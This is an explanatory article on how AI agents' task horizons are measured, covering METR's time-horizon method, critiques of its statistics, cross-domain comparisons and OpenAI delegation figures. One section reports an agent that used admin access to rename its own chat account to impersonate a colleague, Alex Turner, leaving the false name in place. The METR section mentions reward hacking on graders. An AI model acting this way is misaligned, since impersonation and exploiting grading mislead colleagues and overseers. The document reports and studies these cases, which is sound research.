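# Measures of an AI agent's task horizon

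## What makes an agent's task long

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing actions and reading their results until it finishes or something stops it. Agents write and test software, operate web browsers and exchange messages with people. An agent's task horizon is, loosely, the length of the tasks it faces or can manage. Safety researchers care about it because an early mistake in a long task can affect more later steps, and because people rarely watch every step of an agent that works for hours.

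Task length has no agreed unit. A task can count as long because a person would need many hours to do it, because the agent takes hundreds of actions, because the agent takes days to finish it, or because its effects appear months later. A task that is long by one measure is often short by another, so a statement about long tasks means little without a unit.

### How an agent works through a task

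*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows to complete a task. A program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, or a final message, which ends the cycle. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The prompt grows on every pass, but a model can handle only a limited number of tokens (roughly, short words or pieces of longer ones) at once. This limit is called its context window. To stay within it, Codex replaces the conversation with a condensed version once the token count passes a threshold.

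The software around the model is called the harness, or scaffold. It passes context to the model, carries out the model's actions and enforces limits. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. The same is true of measuring how long an agent's work takes. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first action to the last. Anthropic calls this a "trial", and other authors call it an "episode" or "trajectory". Whether a run succeeded usually depends on the state of the environment at the end. For example, if an agent says it has booked a flight, the grader checks the database for the reservation.

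An action is one command or tool call. A turn is one reply by the model, which may contain several actions. In 32,370 runs on the machine-generated tasks of *Interlock* (2026), agents averaged about 28 turns, 42 tool calls and 84,000 tokens. Runs in another collection, ClawGym, averaged about 12 turns, 15 tool calls and 15,000 tokens. The Interlock runs are therefore 2.3 times as long in turns, 2.9 times as long in tool calls and 5.6 times as long in tokens. Authors also define these terms differently. Bolin uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the agent's final answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls.

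### A horizon of a task, a run or a model

Authors use "horizon" for a property of a task, a property of a single run, or an ability of a model, and they do not always make clear which.

In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long-horizon agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) treat horizon as a property of the task. They define it as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions with the environment that lead from the starting state to completion, regardless of which system attempts the task. They distinguish it from the number of tokens a model can attend to at once and from whether a system remembers anything between sessions. A harness that summarizes aggressively can get a model with a small context window through a long task. A model with a very large window may still start every session with no memory of earlier ones. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent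 Learning and Transfer* (2026) uses the term the same way in its experiments, where the horizon is the number of table operations a task requires (4, 8 or 16 in the main set), however many calls an agent makes.

The horizon can also be a property of an agent's run rather than of its task. *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference* (2026) defines a run's "effective action horizon" as the number of tokens the agent generates in it. The paper aims to shrink this horizon while keeping the task and the agent's behavior the same.

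The term "horizon" can also apply to a model. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses it for how much a model can execute, and reports that larger models can execute more turns. The best-known figure of this kind is the 50% time horizon from the evaluation organization METR, which is measured in human working time. Chen and colleagues call such a figure "autonomy time" to distinguish it from a task's horizon.

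The easiest of these mistakes to make is confusing runs with tasks. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) examined collections of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a terminal. The builders of these collections usually report a task's length as the number of turns some model took, but Huang and colleagues found that this number largely reflects how that model tends to behave.

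### Required and realized length

Required length is the minimum a task needs, and realized length is what a particular run used. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines the minimum as the number of effective actions taken by an optimal policy, an agent that always makes the best choice. In the paper's example, buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a shopping site takes eight actions, from the search through the price filter to the checkout. If an agent takes fifty actions on a simple task because it keeps failing at one part, the task is still short.

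According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. The extra sixty operations are errors and their aftermath, but someone who saw only the log would think the task itself was four times as long.

Failure can also shorten a run. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software company where every agent attempts the same 175 office and programming tasks, and it counts each call to the model as a step. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30% of the tasks and averaged 27 steps. Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 11% and averaged 40 steps, and Xu and colleagues found it stuck in loops or exploring aimlessly. GPT-4o completed 9% and averaged fewer than 15 steps, and it seemed to them to give up early on tasks beyond its reach. Ranking the models by cost gives yet another order, since Gemini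 2.0 Flash's runs cost about $0.60 each and Gemini 2.5 Pro's about $4.20.

Required length is therefore the better description of a task, but it is much harder to determine. Wang, Bai and colleagues propose using expert demonstrations, solvers with full knowledge of the task, or a formal specification, though none of these is available for many real tasks. The minimum also depends on the actions available. For example, a one-click purchase button would reduce the number of steps below eight without changing what the customer wants.

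### The agent that waited for Alex Turner

One released run from TheAgentCompany, which Wang, Wen and colleagues reconstruct from its log, shows how much the measures can differ. An agent built on Amazon's Nova Pro model has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository is, then copy the repository and start a server. Another language model plays the colleagues, who answer through the company chat.

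The agent is logged in to the chat as an administrator. It opens the page for managing user accounts with its second browser action, and seven actions later it has changed the name and username of its own account to "Alex Turner". The directory now lists two people with that name. (Xu and colleagues described the trick as renaming another user, but in the log, the agent renames its own account.) The agent then guesses web addresses for the repository and the company wiki and runs two web searches, all without success. Next it opens a direct conversation with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and writes "Hi Alex", followed by its question. It answers each of the next 81 prompts to continue by saying that it is waiting for Alex Turner. The run ends with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

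This run is long when measured in actions, with 98 in a log of 201 events. But the agent spent 81 of those actions waiting, which leaves about 17 for everything else. The count was high partly because the harness kept prompting the agent to continue. If the harness had paused the agent until a chat message arrived, the same wait might have taken a single action.

The run took 22 minutes, or roughly 13 seconds per action. That is short for a task that involves waiting on a colleague, who in a real office might not answer until the next day.

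Nobody knows the human completion time because Xu and colleagues lacked the resources to have professionals attempt the tasks. A person comfortable with the chat program would presumably also have looked up Alex Turner, asked, and spent most of the time waiting.

The agent only had to find the right colleague, send a question, read the reply, copy a repository and start a server. Some of these steps may need several commands, but they seem unlikely to add up to anything near 98. The steps form a short chain, since the agent could not copy the repository before it knew the location, or start the server before it had the code. The 81 waiting turns did not lengthen that chain, because none of them used anything new from the turn before. The task also required little planning, because the instruction already gave the order of the steps.

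Wang, Wen and colleagues report no token count, but the task would probably look short if measured by the tokens the agent wrote and long if measured by the tokens it read. The agent wrote little, since each statement that it is waiting is short. If the harness sent the accumulated conversation back to the model every time, as Codex does, the model read the same material 81 times.

The agent made two changes to outside systems, so by that measure the run has a length of two. It renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Wang, Wen and colleagues consider these changes to be what matters in the run, and they seem right. Both took effect immediately, before the waiting began, and the new name remained after the run ended. In a real company, somebody who wrote to Alex Turner weeks later might have reached the agent's account instead.

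### Two definitions of a long task

In *The Horizon Gap*, Wang, Wen and colleagues argue that no single count of steps defines a long task. They note that a run's length can be measured in passes through the agent's loop, tool calls, tokens, clock time, changes to outside systems, participating agents or sessions, and that benchmarks stress different measures. Runs in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, exceed 20 million tokens although the decisions are simple, while RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, fixes time budgets of up to eight hours. The paper reserves the term "long-horizon" for tasks whose outcome "materially depends" on whether the agent keeps track of state, respects the dependencies between steps or recovers from trouble over many interactions. By this definition, an agent that performs badly can produce a long run on a short task.

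The Alex Turner task arguably counts as long, even though it requires few steps. The agent had to keep track of whom it had asked, and everything after the question depended on the answer. When no answer came, it could have recovered by looking again at the conversation header, which showed the recipient's name. Renaming a thousand files by a fixed rule would probably not count, because a mistake on one file doesn't affect the others.

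This definition captures what makes long tasks risky: an error can persist, and later steps can build on it. But it gives only a yes or no answer and sets no threshold for "materially", so it cannot rank two tasks or show progress from one year to the next. An agent also needs to recover only if it has gone wrong, so the definition again depends on the agent's competence when it should describe the task.

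Chen and colleagues use a count whose unit can be decisions, actions or interactions, and the Interlock runs show that these counts differ in practice. The count also gives every step the same weight, whether everything later depends on it or nothing does. Comparing tasks or agents is still hard without a count, but the count needs a stated unit and a statement of whether it describes the task or the run.

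The main measures are these:

- Human completion time is how long a skilled person with little prior context takes to finish the task.
- The action count is the number of commands or tool calls in a run.
- Work, a term that Huang and colleagues take from parallel computing, is the number of operations a task needs from someone who already knows the state of the environment.
- Serial depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because each depends on the output of the one before.
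- Planning depth is how many future steps an agent must work out before it acts.
- Elapsed time is the clock time from the start of a run to its end, waiting included.
- Agent-hours are the running time summed over all agents that work in parallel.
- The inference budget is the number of tokens, or the amount of money, that a run may use.
- The delay before consequences is the time between an action and the moment its effects occur, which may be earlier than the moment anyone notices them.

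## Human completion time as a measure of task length

A major advantage of human completion time over counts of turns or tokens is that it does not depend on the agent. The nonprofit METR ranks tasks by how long people take to complete them, and defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which its success rate drops to one half.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The tasks have to be self-contained and well specified, and a program has to be able to score the result. METR does not count a bundle of small independent jobs as one long task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems of eight hours each. A new set of 66 single-step tasks, none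 longer than 30 seconds, covered the shortest lengths. One of these is to pick out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person about three seconds. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples alone.

METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These people work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, have about five years of experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR keeps only the times of people who succeed and takes their geometric mean, which gives a single slow person less influence than the ordinary average would. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues collected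 more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. For 21 tasks without human times, they used researchers' estimates.

Next, agents attempt the same tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff choose a harness for each model using a small set of practice tasks, then launch six independent runs per task, with limits on time and tokens. Kwa and colleagues used eight runs. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task gives a continuous score, METR sets a pass mark at human level, which for RE-Bench is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, and rescore those runs.

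METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each agent's success rates on the tasks. The curve predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human completion time, so going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from ten hours to twenty. Similar tasks get less weight so that a large family of them can't dominate the result. Each task in a family of 16 counts a quarter as much as a task with no similar tasks. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human completion times at which the curve crosses those success rates.

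### The curve and the 80% horizon

The curve has the formula

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human completion time, h is the 50% horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the ratio is 1 and p is one half, whatever b is.

At the 80% horizon, p is 0.8, so 1 + (t/h)^b = 1.25 and t = h·4^(-1/b). If an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours and b is 0.86, its 80% horizon is about two hours. Its predicted success rate is 88% on one-hour tasks and 23% on tasks that take a person forty hours. If b were 2, the 80% horizon would be five hours. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to values of b between about 0.77 and 1.

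For the ten-hour agent, the formula would also give a 99% horizon of just under three minutes. But METR publishes no 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could greatly change the result.

The 80% horizon depends on results across the whole curve, because the fit can adjust only h and b, so results at one end change the other. Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR on the metric's limitations (2026), points out that getting better at long tasks an agent usually fails can lower its 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve.

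It is equally odd that passing more short tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. In a research note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry changed the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this strictly improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The real model had failed a few trivial tasks, and those failures made the fitted logistic curve shallower, with b at roughly 0.6. Without them, b rose to just under 1. Until March 2026, METR's code also contained a mistaken penalty that made the curves too shallow. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

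Barry tried eleven other ways to fit the data. The reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A logistic curve with the same slope for all models predicted held-out tasks best. If the slope really is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and adds no information about which model is more reliable.

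The logistic formula is not based on a theory of how agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and compares the logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves produce nearly the same ranking of models, and their horizons are of the same order of magnitude. Unlike the logistic formula, half-life and Weibull models start from an agent's risk of failing as a task goes on.

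### From t-AGI to the current figures

Kwa and colleagues credit Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, with the idea of describing AI capabilities in human working time. In 2023 Ngo proposed the term "t-AGI" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) for a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have a set time t, such as one minute, for each task. METR's horizon covers a narrower range, mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and an agent only has to reach a pass mark, not to beat an expert.

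Kwa and colleagues found a horizon of two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for its o3 (2025). Over that period, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every 207 days.

In January 2026, METR replaced its task suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. When METR remeasured 14 models, several results changed a lot. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Because older models' horizons fell and newer models' horizons rose, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. Most of the models were the same in both calculations, so this apparent acceleration came largely from the choice of tasks.

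New models soon reached the upper limit of what the task suite could measure. In March 2026, after removing the mistaken penalty from its code, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

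In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that horizons double about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That doubling time, about 110 days, is roughly half of what Kwa and colleagues found. It isn't clearly shorter than in the January results, which gave 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The estimated doubling time depends on the starting date as well as the tasks.

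Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, also found that progress had sped up on three of four capability metrics, including METR's 50% horizon. All three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers.

Extrapolation is less reliable. Kwa and colleagues' trend implied a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 27 hours, a doubling every 3.6 months would reach that length around September 2027. But Moss (*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, 2026) fitted four reasonable trends to the Time Horizon 1.1 data and found that they fit about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

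### What a 27-hour horizon does not mean

The 27 hours in a 27-hour horizon are the time a person would need, not the time the agent works. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up less.

A 50% horizon of 27 hours also does not mean that anyone can safely leave the agent alone for that long. By definition, the agent fails half the time on tasks of that length. The scoring records only whether the result passed, so a harmless failure and a destructive one count the same. The agent that renamed its own account while looking for Alex Turner would have been scored as an ordinary failure.

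Agents succeed consistently on some tasks near their horizon and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern throughout METR's data. When a model attempted a task several times, the results were all successes or all failures in 83% of cases. If each run were an independent draw from METR's curve, the share would be about 60%. Trying again is therefore less useful than a 50% success rate suggests, and an agent's record on a particular kind of task is a better guide to whether it will succeed than its horizon is.

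### People who are new to the project

The people METR times know their field but not the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Most professionals already know the code they work on, remember earlier conversations and have seen similar problems before, so the same task can take them much less time.

Kwa and colleagues found that, on a small set of METR's own code changes, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the issues as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times.

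That is a good argument for METR's choice, since an agent usually also starts without context. But it limits what an employer can infer from the horizon. At those ratios, a job that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The comparison covers too few tasks to provide a conversion factor, and the gap is probably smaller on self-contained tasks, where knowing the project helps less. Still, an employer can't assume that an agent with an eight-hour horizon can do an experienced employee's day of work, even in software. Human completion time is a less useful measure in other domains and for tasks that call for judgment.

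### Errors in the human times

METR fits its curve as if each human time were exact, although completion times vary widely between people. Barry estimated from tasks with several successful attempts that 80% of individual times fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. Where METR has no usable human time, a researcher guesses, sometimes with an expert's help, and 80% of those guesses fall within a factor of four. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 have guessed times.

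Noise in the task times probably makes the longest ones too long on the whole, because some tasks rank among the longest partly through being overestimated. That inflates the horizons of the best models. To estimate by how much, METR's Barry added artificial noise to the task times, recorded how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. The result suggested that correcting for the noise might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but any reduction from zero to 60% was possible. Barry also tried capping every task at eight hours, which lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%. Some models' horizons stayed above eight hours even then, so a few wildly overestimated tasks can't explain them.

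*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) examines how errors in the human times affect the trend. The reanalysis found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a ten-hour horizon could really be about 4 hours or 23 hours.

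Such an error does not change the trend, because the chance of success in the formula depends only on t/h. If every human time is 2.3 times too short, every horizon is also 2.3 times too short, and the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same. A doubling time depends only on those ratios.

In Kwa and colleagues' data, only 286 of 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and METR leaves the failures out of its averages. This makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because someone who gives up after five hours would have needed more than five. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28 to 47%. This correction changes horizons in the opposite direction from Barry's, but the two do not necessarily cancel.

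If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times would be too short mainly for long tasks. Correcting them would raise the newest models' horizons more than the older models', so the doubling time would be shorter than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not test this without data on who did which task, and asked METR for it.

### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Even perfectly accurate human times might not measure how difficult tasks are for an AI. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. To check this, Nguyen and Fithian used item-response theory, a set of statistical methods common in standardized testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, from who answered what correctly. The test-takers were 26 AI models, and the questions were METR's 228 tasks. They replaced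 the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve that could bend to fit the data but never go down.

The spline is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 human minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. On average, tasks that take a person 25 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 3 minutes. A model therefore needs much less extra ability to move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

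Nguyen and Fithian tested their approach by predicting results on families of tasks left out of the fit. It scored better than a logistic curve with a shared slope on all twelve of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the two approaches produce nearly the same curves. So the reanalysis mainly changes how to interpret the early part of the trend, where a rise from 4 minutes to 15 looks like almost two doublings but may have been a small advance.

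Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and better than the researchers' own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how capable the models are even where its labels in minutes are off, but a measure of task length needs those minutes to be accurate.

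### The shortage of very long tasks

Nguyen and Fithian warn that the spline could flatten again or steepen beyond the range of their data. Time Horizon 1.1 contains no task longer than 30 hours, and only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times.

Because the suite has so few tasks, a handful can change a leading model's horizon by hours. When Barry's note for METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench, where the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thought the high scores looked legitimate. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in the horizons, often a factor of two in each direction.

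The new suite covers longer tasks, but Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that its human times are also mostly estimates. The 27-hour figure is therefore better evidence that models can now manage tasks that take people days than that the exact value is 27 hours rather than 15 or 50.

Timing people on more long tasks would be slow and expensive. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025), Kwa explained that METR had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, and had spent over $150,000. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than all the human attempts in Kwa and colleagues' paper took combined. Some attempts would fail, and their times would not count.

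## How far human time carries beyond software benchmarks

Anyone who applies METR's horizons to work outside software and related fields assumes that an hour of human work is about equally hard for an agent in any field. That assumption can be badly wrong. A chess engine plausibly has a time horizon of years, while in early 2025 the best agents still failed about half the time at computer tasks that take a person a few minutes with a mouse.

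### Nine benchmarks compared

Both examples come from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), which estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. METR fitted the same S-shaped curve as before to public scores rather than running the agents again, and adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. When a benchmark published scores by question or difficulty level, METR could estimate both the horizon and the steepness of the curve. An overall percentage isn't enough to determine both, so for benchmarks that published only that, METR used the steepness from its own software tasks, where each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and found the horizon that would reproduce the score. Tested on METR's own tasks, this method gave horizons within a factor of two of the original ones, and usually within 25%.

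The human times were rougher. Thomas Kwa timed himself on contest mathematics problems. For competitive programming, he assumed that easy, medium and hard problems take 8, 20 and 40 minutes, based on practice for job interviews. For Tesla's self-driving software, METR converted miles into hours and counted an hour without the driver taking over as success at an hour-long task.

Horizons for science questions, contest mathematics and programming were all roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter, roughly two years behind, but grew about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

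Inaccurate mouse clicks may partly explain why agents struggled with computer tasks. The OSWorld paper, which introduced a benchmark of desktop tasks, found such clicks in more than 75% of the failures it sampled, often after the agent had planned the right steps. But agents also did poorly on WebArena, where they read a web page's underlying structure instead of a screenshot, so misplaced clicks can't be the whole explanation.

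A time horizon makes no sense in some domains, such as answering questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos shorter than two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline gives a "horizon" of more than 1,000 minutes, mostly because video length matters so little. A person can also skip through a long video. To check whether irrelevant footage explained the result, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions with the relevant segments labeled, but the length of those segments made no clear difference either. METR suspects that questions about long videos don't take more steps to answer than questions about short ones.

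Price also fails as a substitute for human time. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, price did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed. This surprised METR, because the jobs resemble its own software tasks.

The individual horizons are now out of date. The spread between domains is more useful, though the real spread is probably wider. METR pointed out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out.

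Horizons can also differ a lot within a single field. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems and gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours, compared with METR's figure of about 12 hours for the same model.

### Clean and messy tasks

Much paid work is messier than METR's well-specified, automatically scored tasks. The goal may be vague and the standards unwritten, and somebody has to judge whether the result is good.

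Even in software, an agent's measured success can depend on how its work is scored. METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a set of real software issues and found that its solutions passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. Reviewers read 15 of the submissions and found none that a maintainer could have merged without changes. The sample is small and the model is old, so the size of the gap probably doesn't carry over to current agents, but the cause still applies because test suites check only what someone wrote a test for.

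In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that call for judgment to METR's measurements. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

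METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the verdict that no design was useful, unless the bar is somewhat below usefulness.

These results don't yield a horizon in hours, because METR tested only a few such tasks and a rating against a standard has no obvious conversion into human time. But the results do suggest that length isn't the only obstacle. Scoring an argument presumably takes a person minutes or perhaps an hour, far less than the 27 hours needed for software tasks that the best models now complete with a 50% success rate.

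A likely cause is reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. It rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best when a computer can check the answer quickly. It is much harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Epoch AI gives the same reason for doubting that the recent acceleration extends to work that is hard to verify.

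### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

Benchmarks can only approximate real work, but OpenAI has published figures on the tasks its own researchers give to coding agents, most recently in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026). On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

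Both the success rates and the human times are estimates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, an earlier report from September 2026, describes the basic approach. An AI agent classified the researchers' sessions by outcome, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed, to approximate their difficulty. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably removed many of the messiest ones, so even these figures may lean toward work that is easy to check.

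In the six months before the September report, researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures count only successes without intervention. That is the right way to measure autonomy, but it can understate what agents can do, because a researcher may step in to save time or after changing their mind, even when the agent would have succeeded alone.

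OpenAI revised its method for the November comparison and warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Such a change would matter because success depends heavily on the kind of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August to mid-October, agents succeeded most often at monitoring training runs for problems (79%) and least often at writing code for running and serving models (25%).

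If researchers had delegated only the harder kind of task in March, and monitoring had made up 39% of tasks by October, overall success would have risen from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. The real shift was surely less extreme, but OpenAI's September report lists monitoring among the activities that had grown notably since January. It also describes researchers delegating longer and more ambitious work, which could have lowered the success rate, so the net effect of the changing tasks could be positive or negative. To separate that effect from improvement in the agents, OpenAI would have to give the March and October agents the same tasks.

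### Naam's case against the charts

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) used OpenAI's figures and similar ones from Google to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do at work. Naam compared horizons at 80% success. According to Faisal, Naam put the real-work horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. The forecasts in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, were more than 110 times as long as the real-work horizon at either company.

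Naam blames the gap on task selection. Benchmark builders need results that a machine can score, so their benchmarks contain a larger share of clearly defined tasks than real work does. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

The 16-minute figure is plausible. OpenAI's two success rates for October are enough to fit METR's curve if each band is represented by its geometric midpoint (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours). The same calculation works for March.

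| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

But the calculation also shows how fragile an 80% horizon is. Both success rates come from tasks of at least two hours, so the 16-minute figure depends on extending the curve to much shorter tasks. The October curve is shallower than the March one, and with March's slope, October's 80% horizon would have been about 33 minutes. Errors in the estimated human times could also flatten the curve. Sixteen minutes falls in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for models, so a small change in measured ability could move the horizon a long way.

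At a 50% success rate, the implied horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than the 3.6-month doubling time METR reports for its benchmark tasks. In the same data, the horizon at 80% grew by less than a third. Naam's claim about slow progress therefore depends heavily on the choice of success rate, and the changing mix of tasks makes either trend uncertain.

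### How much of the gap remains

Naam's benchmark horizons are conversions from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR did not measure them. For the best models on 1 September, the conversion gives 26.7 hours at 80% success, 133 times Naam's central estimate for OpenAI. METR's own figure in November was up to 27 hours, but at 50% success. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, as Kwa and colleagues found for older models, METR's measurement implies an 80% horizon of roughly five to seven hours. The ratio of 133 therefore looks far too high. The implied 80% horizon is still about 17 to 25 times the 16 minutes, and at 50% success the gap is about 12 times.

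Some delegated tasks may also have been impossible. A researcher can ask an agent for a speedup that the hardware doesn't allow, or to find a bug that doesn't exist. Most of METR's tasks have been completed by a person. Impossible tasks especially distort an 80% horizon, because if more than a fifth of all tasks are impossible, no agent can reach 80% success at any length.

Impossible tasks account for only part of the gap, unless they were much more common among long tasks. If a fifth of the tasks in both of OpenAI's bands were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 44 minutes instead of 16, and Naam's ratio of 33 would fall to about 12. At most 54% of the two-to-four-hour tasks could have been impossible, since agents completed the other 46%. Even if that many were impossible, and the same share of the longer tasks, agents would have completed only 76% of the possible tasks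 in the four-to-eight-hour band.

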